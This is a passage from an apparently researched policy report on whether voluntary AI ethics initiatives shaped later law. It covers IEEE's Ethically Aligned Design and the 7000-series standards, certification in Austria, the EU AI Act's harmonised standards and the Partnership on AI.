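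The advisers could brief the chair and suggest priorities, but only the commissioners could vote to sue a company or begin writing a rule. National Law Review describes the group as informal and its job as advising on emerging technology. In August 2022 the FTC asked for comments on possible rules for commercial surveillance and automated decisions, but it had not adopted any when Khan left in January 2025. All three advisers had left by the end of 2022, and Kak and Myers West went back to run AI Now.

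These appointments are good evidence that a 2016 initiative produced people a regulator wanted to hear from, but weaker evidence that voluntary principles became law, because AI Now's leaders had by then become critics of company self-regulation. Whittaker had helped organise staff protests at Google before she left in 2019.

### How to tell descent from resemblance

A law can require transparency without having been influenced by an earlier document that recommends it. There are hundreds of soft law programmes, many of them about transparency and bias, so even a legislature that had read none of them would repeat some of their words.

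The simplest evidence that a law drew on an earlier initiative is a citation in the law or in an official explanation of it. Drafting records can be even better evidence if they show officials taking a passage from the earlier document or choosing it over an alternative. Shared authors make influence plausible, but a person who worked on both texts may have brought the same idea to each from somewhere else. Without any of these, an unusual definition or scale found in only one earlier document would be much stronger evidence than a common word like "fairness".

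The claim that a later rule came from a voluntary document would be weaker if an older source explained both texts, if drafting records showed that officials had considered the document and rejected it, or if countries where nobody had used the document had near-identical rules.

Several claimed links look quite different when judged this way:

| Earlier document | Later document | Evidence of a link | Limits |
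|---|---|---|---|
| British research councils' robotics principles | BS 8611, a British standard on robot ethics (April 2016) | The standard incorporates the principles | Guidance only; work began before the 2016 wave |
| Asilomar principles, agreed at a Future of Life Institute conference (January 2017) | California legislative resolution (2018) | The resolution names the principles | Expresses support and requires nothing |
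| *Ethically Aligned Design* | OECD principles (2019) | An OECD paper noted a "close affinity", according to Desmond | Resemblance only |
| OECD principles (May 2019) | G20 principles (June 2019) | The G20 drew heavily on the OECD text, according to Johnson and Bowman | Neither is binding |
| NIST risk framework (2023) | Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | The law names the framework as part of a possible legal defence | NIST's framework is not a product of the 2016 wave |

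Claims of influence tend to grow with retelling. Desmond's 2020 article mentions an affinity between *Ethically Aligned Design* and the OECD principles. AI and Faith's later biography, *John C. Havens*, says the OECD and the United Nations "utilized" the document to create their principles, policies and technology. That may be true, but it needs a drafting record to support it. The Partnership on AI may also have indirectly influenced the Colorado statute, because it sent NIST its suggestions, but only NIST's records could show whether those suggestions changed anything. Japan's 2016 proposal to the G7 and AI Now's work on impact assessments are more promising candidates for influence on later rules. Canada's government later required such assessments for some of its own systems.

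Supporters most often cite the European Union's AI Act. BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* calls it a prime example of guidelines becoming binding rules. The Act's preamble refers to the Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines and lists their seven principles. Raja Chatila, who chaired the IEEE initiative, also served on the expert group that wrote those guidelines.

But the group based its principles on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, as *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI* points out, and the Charter is much older than any of the 2016 initiatives. Kaminski (2025), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, traces the core structure of the Act's binding part to another source, Europe's product safety regime. The clearest trace of the voluntary work is in the Act's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but does not itself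 impose duties.

Europe also reversed the order that Winfield and Jirotka described. Legislators passed the Act in 2024, before European standards bodies had finished the technical standards for complying with it. The Act was creating demand for voluntary standards while it was still a proposal. Neppel (2022) presented the IEEE's certification programme as a way to show progress towards the coming law.

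The standards were late. The European Parliament then backed a delay for high-risk systems, partly to leave time to prepare the standards, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. *Europe regulates the AI it doesn't build* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council voted in June 2026 to postpone the EU AI Act's heaviest obligations by sixteen months.

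## How the IEEE initiative turned a discussion document into standards

IEEE worked on its ethical guidance and its technical standards at the same time. Its standards board authorised the first of three early standards projects on 30 June 2016 and the other two on 7 December. The first public draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* came out on 13 December. Some people worked on both. Katryna Dow, for example, co-chaired the committee that wrote about personal data and chaired a working group on software agents that would handle such data for their owners.

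### From a first draft to a first edition

The first draft was 136 pages long, including 29 pages about the members of the executive committee. Eight committees each wrote a section, on subjects from personal data to autonomous weapons. Each section listed "issues" followed by "candidate recommendations". For instance, the committee on design methods complained that degree programmes left out ethics and that engineers built products from components whose workings they could not inspect. The recommendations were candidates because the committees were still debating the options, and they asked the public to comment by 6 March 2017.

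Readers sent more than 200 pages of comments on the first draft. The second draft, published in December 2017, added five sections and drew more than 300 pages of comments. IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* reproduces the comments on the second draft as received. Of the 73 entries in its table of contents, 16 came from groups at the University of Virginia, apparently engineering students. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and contributors from Intel also responded. None of the five companies that founded the Partnership on AI appears in the list, although Francesca Rossi of IBM, one of the five, sat on the initiative's executive committee.

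Some of the comments were sharp. Ross Nippoldt, a software tester, listed banking, car making and tobacco as industries that had failed to police themselves, and asked IEEE to recommend unbiased checks by third parties. Karen Rivoire, who worked in human resources, thought a single page of questions would change behaviour more than a full report. Emil Vlad, an engineer, sent 18 numbered points. He doubted that people could understand how a very complex system reached its answers, since companies often use AI on problems that are too hard for people. He also wanted engineers to build ethically neutral machines and let each buyer load the values it wanted as settings.

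The first edition, published in 2019, was more than twice as long as the first draft and dropped the word "candidate" from its recommendations. It expanded the general principles from four to eight, adding well-being, people's control over their own data, effectiveness and competence. Seven of the eight use "shall", the word that marks a mandatory requirement in a technical standard. But the document was still only guidance, and nobody could check compliance with much of it. One principle calls for the makers of AI to guard against "all potential misuses", which no engineer could show they had done. Another is that the basis of a decision should always be discoverable, despite Vlad's doubts.

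The first edition left out the chapters on autonomous weapons, the safety of highly capable AI, and extended reality (which includes virtual reality). The first two subjects had made up a quarter of the sections in the 2016 draft. IEEE gave timing as the reason. Its reviewers were also checking whether chapters fitted IEEE's policy statements and kept the organization neutral in fields where it might later become active. A chapter on weapons might well have struggled to pass that review, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

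### Fourteen projects and nine standards

An IEEE standard starts with a project authorisation, which lasts about four years, though the standards board can renew it. Volunteers in a working group then write a draft, and a larger group votes on it. For the draft to pass, at least three quarters of the voters must return a ballot, and at least three quarters of those who vote yes or no must approve. The working group must respond to any comments that voters attach.

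The first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* lists 14 projects, P7000 to P7013. IEEE drops the P when it publishes a standard. The first edition credits eight projects to the committees that wrote it and names only a sponsoring IEEE society for the other six. Most dates in the table come from IEEE's public records, such as those for IEEE 7000, IEEE 7001, IEEE 7002, IEEE 7005 and IEEE 7007.

| Project | Subject | Opened | Published, or latest known state | Years taken |
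|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7000 | Ethical concerns during system design | June 2016 | September 2021 | 5.2 |
| 7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | December 2016 | March 2022 | 5.2 |
| 7002 | Data privacy process | December 2016 | April 2022 | 5.4 |
| 7003 | Algorithmic bias | Early 2017 | January 2025 | Over 7 |
| P7004 | Child and student data | 2017 | Unfinished, March 2026 | – |
| 7005 | Employers' use of data | March 2017 | November 2021 | 4.7 |
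| P7006 | Personal data AI agent | March 2017 | No standard; authorisation due to end December 2021 | – |
| 7007 | Formal vocabulary for ethical robotics | May 2017 | November 2021 | 4.5 |
| P7008 | Nudging by robots and AI | June 2017 | Unfinished, August 2026 | – |
| 7009 | Fail-safe design | June 2017 | July 2024 | 7.1 |
| 7010 | Effects on human well-being | 2017 | 2020 | About 3 |
| P7011 | Trustworthiness of news sources | By early 2018 | Unfinished, July 2026 | – |
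| 7012 | Machine-readable privacy terms | December 2017 | January 2026 | 8.1 |
| P7013 | Automated facial analysis | By early 2018 | Withdrawn by January 2020 | – |
| 7014 (added later) | Emulated empathy | By December 2019 | June 2024 | At least 4.5 |

The official names of the standards carry the year of approval, so IEEE 7001-2021 came out in 2022.

Nine of the original 14 projects produced a standard. Those nine took a median of about five years and three months from authorisation to publication. This figure makes the process look faster than it was, because it leaves out the five projects that never finished. If those five are counted as slower than the other nine, the median for all 14 rises to more than seven years. The quickest, IEEE 7010, is a recommended practice, which gives advice rather than mandatory requirements.

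The time these standards took weakens Marchant's case for soft law, which rested partly on how slowly agencies write rules. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and legislators adopted it a little over three years later, in 2024. Three of IEEE's nine standards, including the one on bias, came out after that. The comparison is rough because the Act left much of the technical detail to standards bodies, but a standard that takes seven years can hardly provide guidance while legislators are still working on a law.

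Some of the delay came from how volunteer groups work. Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!* reports that the bias standard took seven years, and IEEE had to authorise that project again in 2023. The standards board also renewed P7004, on children's data, in 2020. The authorisation for P7006, Dow's project on personal data agents, was due to expire at the end of 2021.

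P7008 covers nudges, which are designs that subtly steer people's behaviour. Its draft would require an organisation to produce specific documents as evidence that it had tried to prevent harm. IP-Watch (2017) reported P7008 among the new projects in November 2017, and IEEE still listed it as a draft in August 2026. Over that period, conversational AI went from a novelty to an everyday product, and it can nudge people far more personally than most software of 2017 could.

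### The facial analysis project

P7013, on software that analyses faces, might have become the most demanding standard in the series. The researcher Joy Buolamwini had helped show that commercial programs made far more mistakes about the gender of darker-skinned women than of lighter-skinned men. In August 2018 she reported on the project to its parent committee, according to the IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *IEEE SSIT SC Meeting 04 Minutes* (2018). (SSIT is IEEE's Society on Social Implications of Technology.)

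According to StandICT.eu's *Inclusion and Application Standards for Automated Facial Analysis Technology*, the planned standard would have defined how to measure the diversity of faces in a set of training data and how to report a program's accuracy. It would also have included a rating system for identifying situations in which nobody should use the technology. The rating system would have dealt directly with Ochigame's question of whether anyone should use a system at all.

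There was some demand for such a standard. City officials in Somerville and Oakland had cited the lack of technical standards as a reason for banning facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *IEEE takes on biometric standards for facial recognition to avoid social harms*. But in December 2019 the IEEE SSIT Standards Committee (2019) discussed the project's leadership and prospects for progress, and voted without objection to dissolve the working group. By its January meeting it had also withdrawn the project's authorisation, according to its *IEEE SSIT SC Meeting 14 Notes* (2020).

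The committee still wanted a standard on facial analysis and planned to start a new group, but its July 2026 project list includes nothing on the subject. The minutes contain no sign that companies killed P7013, the project in which IEEE came closest to telling people not to use a technology. If anything, the committee seems to have thought it had too few industry contacts, because it decided to look for more.

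### How IEEE 7000 works

The first project produced IEEE 7000, a standard that applies to IT systems in general, not just AI. It sets out four processes, with a fifth running alongside them. Suppose a housing association wants software that ranks tenants' repair requests by urgency.

The team begins by exploring the context. It describes what the software will do and who will use it, then looks for other people the software will affect, including tenants, the staff who answer the phones and the contractors who do the repairs. The team finds that many older tenants report problems by phone and that some tenants struggle to describe a fault in writing.

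Next, the team asks these people what matters to them and ranks the answers. According to Spiekermann's summary of the standard in Technology and Society, three schools of moral philosophy guide this step. Under utilitarianism, the team considers the good and bad consequences of the software, for instance if every landlord used it. Virtue ethics is about character, so the team might ask whether staff would lose the habit of listening. Duty ethics is about what people owe each other. The standard also recommends drawing on the ethical and spiritual traditions of the place where people will use the system. In the example, tenants care less about average waiting times than about the software classing a damp bedroom as minor with nobody to hear their side. The team ranks being heard first, above speed and cost.

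"Being heard" is too vague to build, so the team has to write an ethical value requirement, a statement of what this particular system must do to uphold the value. The team decides that a tenant who disagrees with a priority can get a person to reconsider it.

In risk-based design, the team looks for ways in which the requirement could fail. Tenants may not know that they can ask for a review, or the staff member who handles it may have no power to change anything. The team deals with these risks by writing two more detailed requirements:

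- Every message about a repair's priority, written or spoken, must explain how to ask for a review.
- A member of staff with the power to change the priority must answer at least 95 percent of review requests within two working days.

An auditor can check both. If tenants ask for 400 reviews in three months, the records must show at least 380 answers on time.

Throughout the project, the team also has to manage transparency, which means recording its decisions and explaining them to the people concerned. If a new manager wants to cut the review staff to save money, the records will show that the 95 percent rule exists because tenants wanted to be heard.

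This approach is almost the opposite of Vlad's proposal to leave ethics to the buyer's settings. In the example, no setting could help a tenant if the developers hadn't built a way to ask for a review.

### What was hard about writing it

According to Spiekermann, vice-chair of the project from 2016 to 2021, 154 experts took part at some point, 34 of them as members of the working group. They were volunteers from several continents and from professions as different as engineering and theology. The group surveyed its members twice in the early months and decided that focusing mainly on "better AI" or ethical algorithms would make the standard's purpose too narrow. The AI ethics initiative's first standards project therefore produced a standard for IT systems of all kinds.

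Spiekermann wrote the first draft in the summer of 2017. Four subgroups then worked on the order of the steps, the control of data, the risk-based design and the ethical foundations. Language was one difficulty, because engineers could not be expected to know what philosophers mean by a virtue or a personal maxim. Because nobody can see or touch a value, members also had to agree on what one is before they could decide whether it could be measured. They also had to fit a long early study of values into the work of software teams, many of which build and revise products in short cycles.

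Another difficulty, which the group called "the two-domain problem", is that the people who plan a new product and the people who engineer it often work separately. A company's planners might promise customers dignity, for example, while its engineers receive only a list of functions. IEEE 7000 tries to bring both kinds of requirement into one plan. Many members also pointed out that engineers do not get enough time or freedom to work on anything beyond a product's functions. Managers still have to allow time for the extra work a standard prescribes.

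Case studies tested the 2018 draft by examining what happened when people used moral philosophy to identify values. These could show whether the method brought up values that a team would otherwise have missed, but not whether the finished products treated people better. Over the next two years, the group revised the draft and answered more than a thousand comments from three ballots. Of the 77 experts who finally voted, 93 percent were in favour, and the standards board approved the seventh draft in June 2021. Spiekermann has described the project as one of the most painful things she has ever done. She is proud of the result but has wondered whether companies will take the extra time to use it.

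### What a process leaves open

The housing association could follow every step of IEEE 7000 and still treat its tenants badly. The standard does not require it to choose 95 percent over 60 percent, or two days over ten. Even two days is a long wait for a family whose heating has failed in January. Staff could also meet the target by answering every request for review within an hour and rejecting them all. The team might also have ranked low cost above being heard before it set any target.

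According to the scope statement for its international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022), IEEE 7000 gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy. IEEE 7005, on employers' use of data, leaves success criteria out of its scope. IEEE 7003, the bias standard, describes ways to find and reduce unwanted bias, but a developer still has to choose a measure of fairness and defend it, so the standard does not settle the dispute over COMPAS.

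This restraint is reasonable because a single ranking of values would suit some communities and offend others, and a standard for every kind of IT system cannot set the right numerical limits for repairs, loans and medical devices. A process also leaves a record, so a landlord that puts cost first has to write that down. But the record can embarrass an organisation only if somebody outside sees it. IEEE describes the standard as supporting communication with "selected stakeholders", whom the organisation using the standard largely chooses.

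Some of the other standards are more definite. IEEE 7012 reverses the usual arrangement in which a website sets its privacy terms and the visitor clicks to accept. The visitor's software points to one or more ready-made agreements, and there is a deal only if the website accepts one of them. Both sides then keep a signed copy that they can use in a dispute. A computer can handle the whole exchange because the terms aren't negotiated.

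### How IEEE 7001 grades transparency

IEEE 7001 has the clearest documented link to *Ethically Aligned Design*. IEEE states in the standard that its working group began in direct response to a recommendation in that document's general principles section. The principle was that people should always be able to discover the basis of a system's decision. The working group had to turn "always" and "discover" into requirements a tester could check.

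Winfield, Booth and colleagues explain in *IEEE P7001* (2021) that the standard covers five groups of people: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale, from level 0 (no transparency) to level 5. A developer can use the scales to set a target before building a system, and an assessor can use them to grade a finished one.

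Level 1 for users requires the maker of a delivery robot to supply information about how it works, including what it will do in typical situations. If the robot stops suddenly on a pavement, its owner, who is the user here, can read that it stops for obstacles but cannot find out why it stopped this time. At level 3, the owner can ask the robot about its latest action and get an immediate, short explanation, perhaps that it mistook a shadow for a kerb. An assessor could check level 1 by reading the manual, but would have to check level 3 by making the robot stop several times and asking for an explanation each time.

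A system can score well for one group and badly for another. The same robot might reach level 3 for its owner but level 0 for accident investigators, if it keeps no record of what its sensors detected. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* gives a similar example from driverless cars, whose simple data recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why.

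The scales make it harder for a company to call a product "transparent" without giving details, because a buyer can ask which level it reaches and for whom. A buyer or regulator still has to decide what level is high enough. Vlad's objection also still applies. A modern AI model can produce a fluent explanation that does not match the calculation behind its decision, so the assessor has to test both whether the system gives an explanation and whether that explanation is true. A high grade does not prove good conduct, since a system can be fully transparent and still treat someone unfairly.

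### The Global Initiative 2.0 and newer projects

In 2023 the initiative's executive committee agreed on a new version, the Global Initiative 2.0. IEEE says a main reason was the growing use of large language models and other generative AI, along with the risk that these systems will spread false information. The new version's subgroups will explore a further family of standards for generative AI, write toolkits for particular industries and governments, build a network of "AI Safety Champions", and campaign to make the 7000 series better known. The campaign suggests that publishing the standards was not enough to get people to use them, even though IEEE offers most of them free.

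The first planned product is a report called "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance". IEEE wants AI governance to build safety in from the start as well as reduce risks as they appear. The 2016 draft had already warned that retrofitting safety into more capable AI might be difficult, but the first edition did not include the chapter with that warning.

New standards have come faster than new general guidance. IEEE 7014, on systems that detect or imitate emotions, came out in June 2024. A companion document followed in 2026 for general-purpose AI products marketed as empathic partners. Its chair, Andrew McStay of Bangor University, had sent comments on the second draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* eight years earlier. Monique Morrow, who helped lead the committee on extended reality, now chairs two projects on that subject and on the metaverse. Gisele Waters, a member of the IEEE 7000 working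 group, chaired a 2025 standard on how public bodies and others should buy AI. The initiative led at least these three people into standards work that outlasted the original document.

As of July 2026, IEEE's *PARs Under Development* listed 26 projects run by the SSIT committee alone and seven it shared with other committees, compared with five published standards. The newer subjects include generative and agentic AI in business (agentic AI carries out tasks as well as answering questions) and AI systems that affect children. Another project, on the accuracy and sources of information in the media, overlaps with P7011, on news sources. P7011 was still on the list more than eight years after it began, with an acting chair.

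## Who uses the IEEE standards and what legal weight they have

A few companies and public bodies have used IEEE's ethics standards. Most of the documented cases are Austrian, and most of the people who describe those cases helped write, promote or apply the standards. Under the EU AI Act, a company is not presumed to comply with the law because it follows an IEEE standard.

### Documented uses of IEEE 7000

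The fullest account of a commercial project is IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, an interview with Svenja Schröder, head of requirements engineering at the Austrian IT consultancy msg Plaut. Her firm was developing a planning system for Austria's largest private education provider, which coaches and trains young people and adults for work. The system was to include an AI assistant, which the firm expected to raise ethical concerns.

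The team ran workshops based on IEEE 7000 to find risks early. Schröder credits the process with building trust, including with the client's works council, which represents employees. The client told the firm it valued the workshops as a place to talk about worries and wishes.

Schröder names no feature that the team added, dropped or changed because of the workshops. The project is therefore good evidence that the standards are used, but not that they have an effect. She also has a reason to be positive, since msg Plaut presents itself as a leader in "digital humanism", a Viennese term for putting people at the centre of technology.

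Slides that Neppel presented for IEEE in 2022 are more specific about design. They include a case study by Sarah Spiekermann and Kathrin Bednar of Yoma, an online platform for young people in Africa. The platform was meant to give young people as much privacy and control as possible, and to let experienced users choose whether to mentor others and whether to respond to approaches from African businesses. Developers can build that choice into the platform, and users can check that it is there. But these were only aims, and Spiekermann had helped lead the work on IEEE 7000, so an outsider would still need to check the finished platform.

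The City of Vienna is potentially a more important user because it buys and runs many systems. It announced in October 2024 that it would use value-based engineering, a method built on IEEE 7000, according to the encyclopedia article *Value-based engineering*. A Meetup event listing from that June, *Digital humanism in practice* (2024), includes a talk on the method at the city and a welcome from Spiekermann at her university. It is unclear which of the city's systems changed as a result.

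Bohr, Pautasso and Zimmermann (2025) published interviews in the magazine *IEEE Software* about how IEEE 7000 was written and first adopted. Interviews can show which steps a team found useful or too slow. They are less useful for estimating how many teams use the standard, because early adopters are probably keener on it than most engineers.

Requirements practitioners work out what a system must do, so they are an obvious audience for IEEE 7000. Their use of existing standards gives some idea of how they might treat it. *A Study about the Knowledge and Use of Requirements Engineering Standards in Industry* (Franch, Glinz and colleagues, 2021) analysed replies from 90 practitioners. About 47 percent of the requirements engineers and business analysts did not know ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, the core standard in their field. Those who used standards mostly did so by personal choice, not because an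 employer, customer or regulator required it.

The survey did not measure use of IEEE 7000, but a newer and more specialised standard is probably no better known. Low use would not show that engineers reject ethics in particular, because many ignore standards of every kind.

### Certification and the ISO edition

IEEE also runs a certification scheme called CertifAIEd, which gives assessors criteria for judging a system and the organisation behind it. The scheme has four sets of criteria, on accountability, transparency, bias and privacy. It is separate from IEEE 7000, which describes how to design a system, and a product can be certified without its developers having followed that standard.

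According to the IEEE Standards Association's *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark*, Vienna was the first city in the world to earn the mark. The certified system assigns a category to each email request that reaches customer service at Wien Energie, an energy company in the Wiener Stadtwerke group, as the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* explains. A mistake could matter if, for example, the software filed a message about a cut-off supply under general questions.

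Slides from Digital Austria (2022) show how much work the assessment took. Accountability alone had 43 criteria. Some were technical, such as analysing errors and reducing false alarms, and others were organisational, such as avoiding "inaction, delay and indifference". The evidence included screenshots, organisation charts, meeting minutes and data analysis results, and the final "Case for Ethics" ran to 150 pages.

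A small company might struggle to produce that much paperwork for an email sorter, but it gave assessors far more to examine than a statement of principles would have. It is unclear what it changed in the software. IEEE SA calls the project a proof of concept, and it was not an independent trial, since IEEE designed the scheme and announced the result.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted IEEE 7000 in November 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. This made it easier for national standards bodies to adopt the text, but did not oblige anyone to follow it.

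In July 2024 Austria's national standards body, Austrian Standards, began certifying people as "ambassadors" for value-based engineering, based on the ISO edition of the IEEE standard and parts of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Austrian Standards receives award for Digital Humanism*, it was the first standards body in Europe to offer such a certificate. The certificate is evidence of a person's knowledge and does not show that any product meets the standard.

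The consultancy, the city, the certifying body and Spiekermann's university are all in Austria, which suggests that a local network of enthusiasts accounts for much of the documented use. New standards may often start this way. Spiekermann's hope that IEEE 7000 would become another ISO 9000 depends on adoption by organisations with no personal connection to the people who wrote it.

The organisations involved could supply much of the missing evidence. msg Plaut could publish the education system's requirements from before and after the workshops. Wien Energie could publish the assessors' recommendations, what it did about them, and how often the software misfiled emails before and after. IEEE could publish download figures and a full count of certified products. A university could give two teams the same brief, have only one follow IEEE 7000, and ask people outside both teams to compare the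 results.

### How a harmonised standard works

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Providers must, for example, manage risks and keep records, but the Act leaves most of the technical detail to standards. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

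A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission. Only three recognised European bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, can write one, according to a Commission reply published by the European Ombudsman. The Commission then checks whether the finished text reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

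Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If a harmonised standard for risk management existed and the company followed it, an authority that doubted its compliance would have to explain why the presumption of compliance was wrong. If the company followed IEEE 7000 instead, it could offer its records as evidence, but it would have to show how they met each requirement in the Act. It could use either standard, because harmonised standards are voluntary too.

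IEEE is not one of the three recognised bodies, so it cannot produce a harmonised standard alone. Its text could still become part of one if CEN and CENELEC adopted or adapted it. The remit of their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, allows it to consider standards from other organisations, according to iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*.

### What the Commission's researchers found in 2023

The Commission's research centre looked into this possibility before the Act became law. In *AI Watch*, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) reviewed five IEEE standards or drafts and three sets of IEEE certification criteria. Two experts read each document separately and then agreed on scores for how well it covered the relevant articles of the proposed Act.

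Each score was roughly breadth multiplied by depth, with 1 meaning full coverage in ideal detail. IEEE 7000 scored 0.56 for risk management, about what a text would get for covering three quarters of an article in three quarters of the ideal detail. The scores are expert judgments, and the reviewers warned readers not to rely on them alone.

IEEE 7000 was liked because it turns ethical values into product requirements that people can trace and check. The nearest ISO text was mostly guidance and dealt with risks to the organisation, whereas the EU AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

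The main gap concerned what happens after design, because the Act requires providers to manage risk throughout a system's life, including after it goes on sale. In the earlier example of the housing association, IEEE 7000 would help the team decide that tenants can ask for a review. It would be less help two years later if the software began to rate damp as less urgent because staff had changed how they recorded it. The reviewers also wanted more on risks specific to AI, such as those from training data. They pointed out that IEEE 7000 accepts many sets of values, so an authority would still have to check whether a company had considered the rights the Act protects.

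The draft of IEEE 7001, on transparency, scored 0.75 for record keeping. It gave specific guidance on logging a system's decisions and internal events, which the reviewers had not found in other standards. It scored only 0.38 for human oversight because it helped people understand a system but did little to help them intervene. Its highest levels went further than the Act and required explanations that existing methods might not reliably provide.

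The reviewers were most enthusiastic about the draft of IEEE 7003, on bias, even though parts of it were unfinished. They called it a very relevant source and recommended that European standards bodies look for ways to use it. ISO's comparable project was then little more than an outline. The IEEE draft still needed more guidance for developers on choosing measures of bias and setting thresholds.

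In this review, Commission researchers closely compared the IEEE texts with the proposed Act and recommended parts of them. That is better evidence of a link between the 2016 initiatives and European law than a shared word like "transparency" would be. But the researchers were only advising, and JTC 21 had to decide what to use.

### What the European committee did next

JTC 21 has not adopted any of the IEEE 7000 series as a harmonised standard. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, lists the committee's major published and planned standards, and none of them is from the IEEE 7000 series. The committee is writing its own standards on the subjects for which the 2023 review recommended IEEE's work. In the table, "EN" marks a European standard and "prEN" a draft.

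| Subject | IEEE text and its 2023 score | JTC 21's standard | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | IEEE 7000: 0.56 | prEN 18228 | Draft sent out for comment, May 2026 |
| Record keeping | IEEE 7001: 0.75 | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
| Transparency | IEEE 7000: 0.33; IEEE 7001: 0.22 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | IEEE 7001: 0.38 | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
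| Bias | IEEE 7003: 0.60 for data governance | prEN 18283 | Draft dated November 2026 |
| Quality management | Bias certification criteria: 0.38 | EN 18286 | In force as a harmonised standard since October 2026 |

IEEE 7000 appears in one of the committee's less important documents, CEN-CENELEC's draft *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025). The draft covers the ISO edition of IEEE 7000 in an informative annex, which imposes no requirements. The finished version of the draft is not tied to any EU directive or regulation, according to the Estonian standards body's entry for it (EVS, *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists*, 2026).

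CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is JTC 21's draft on risk management, the subject for which IEEE 7000 looked most useful. It covers the whole life of a system, including monitoring after sale, and deals with risks to people rather than to the organisation, so it addresses two of the concerns in the 2023 review. Its requirements incorporate only one other document, which is also a JTC 21 draft. It takes its definitions of "testing" and "life cycle" from standards that IEEE publishes jointly with ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), but these are general engineering standards outside the 7000 series.

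The draft is based on product safety, which fits Kaminski's account of where the Act's structure came from. It shares a limitation with IEEE 7000. A provider must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not say how much risk is acceptable. If the final version keeps this gap and the Commission cites it, a company could gain a legal presumption of conformity while choosing its own limits, within the bounds of the Act.

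JTC 21 may have had several reasons for writing its own texts. CEN and CENELEC have long-standing agreements to share work with ISO and IEC, so they can adopt standards from those two bodies more easily than from IEEE. The ISO edition of IEEE 7000 should have reduced this obstacle. But JTC 21 also turned down joint development with ISO and IEC on two key standards for the Act, according to the European trade union confederation (ETUC, 2024). The committee seems to have wanted control over texts that would have legal effect.

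IEEE was also slow to finish its bias standard. It published the standard in January 2025, two years after the Commission's researchers had recommended the draft. Work on the European bias standard had already begun on 5 November 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. An earlier finish might not have changed the committee's mind, but it would have given European drafters a complete standard to consider.

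JTC 21's members may still have borrowed ideas from IEEE without adopting a whole text. The committee's working papers could show whether members discussed the 2023 recommendations and why they did or did not follow them.

### One harmonised standard and a later deadline

The European committee was late too. In May 2023, the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. After CEN and CENELEC missed that date, the Commission moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a timetable published by the Council of the EU.

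In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures that let a draft standard skip its final formal vote if the earlier consultation went well, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from that consultation would then wait for the next version of the standard. This saves time, but companies may have to work with a first version with known faults still unfixed.

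The first result was EN 18286, a quality management standard that sets out how a provider should organise its work, including who is responsible, what to document and how to control changes to a system. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). It gives companies "a clearer route to demonstrate conformity" with the Act, especially Article 17, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

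It was still the only harmonised standard for the Act on 21 October 2026, when European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) was last updated. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It instead pointed their developers to a voluntary code of practice, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

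The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI. The rules for listed uses, such as hiring, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028.

Once the rules apply, there should be better evidence of who uses the IEEE standards. Annex IV of the Act requires a provider's technical documentation to list the harmonised standards it applied. A provider that applied none must describe its own solutions and list any other relevant standards it used. National authorities can ask to see these files, but the public generally cannot. If the authorities published a count of the standards named in the files, it would show whether companies outside Austria use IEEE 7000 when explaining their work to regulators.

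## Whether the Partnership on AI changed its members' conduct

The Partnership on AI publishes voluntary guidance for its members. Unlike IEEE, it does not write technical standards or certify products. DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and others have used some of the guidance, but there is no clear public case of a member giving up a product, or changing one at real cost, because of the Partnership.

### How the Partnership works

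Apple joined the five founding companies in time for the first full board, and all six supported the early work with multi-year grants, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. The bylaws require equal numbers of board seats for non-profits and companies, as the founders had promised, so the board had six directors from each. Google and DeepMind take turns holding one seat.

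The directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide a project's conclusions. This gives the staff some freedom to publish findings that the companies dislike. It also means a company's director can approve a programme of work without committing the company to any of its recommendations.

The Partnership's published membership terms include no duty to follow its guidance and no penalty for ignoring it. Members make no legally binding promises, according to *Partnership on ai pai welcomes first china baidu member* (2018), but they must "believe in and endeavor to uphold" the Partnership's eight tenets. One tenet is to create a culture of cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists, and it would be hard to prove that a company had broken it. Companies apply to the board to join and, once accepted, make a charitable contribution every year. They cannot earmark their main contribution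 for a particular project.

ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* collects the organisation's tax filings, which run to 2024.

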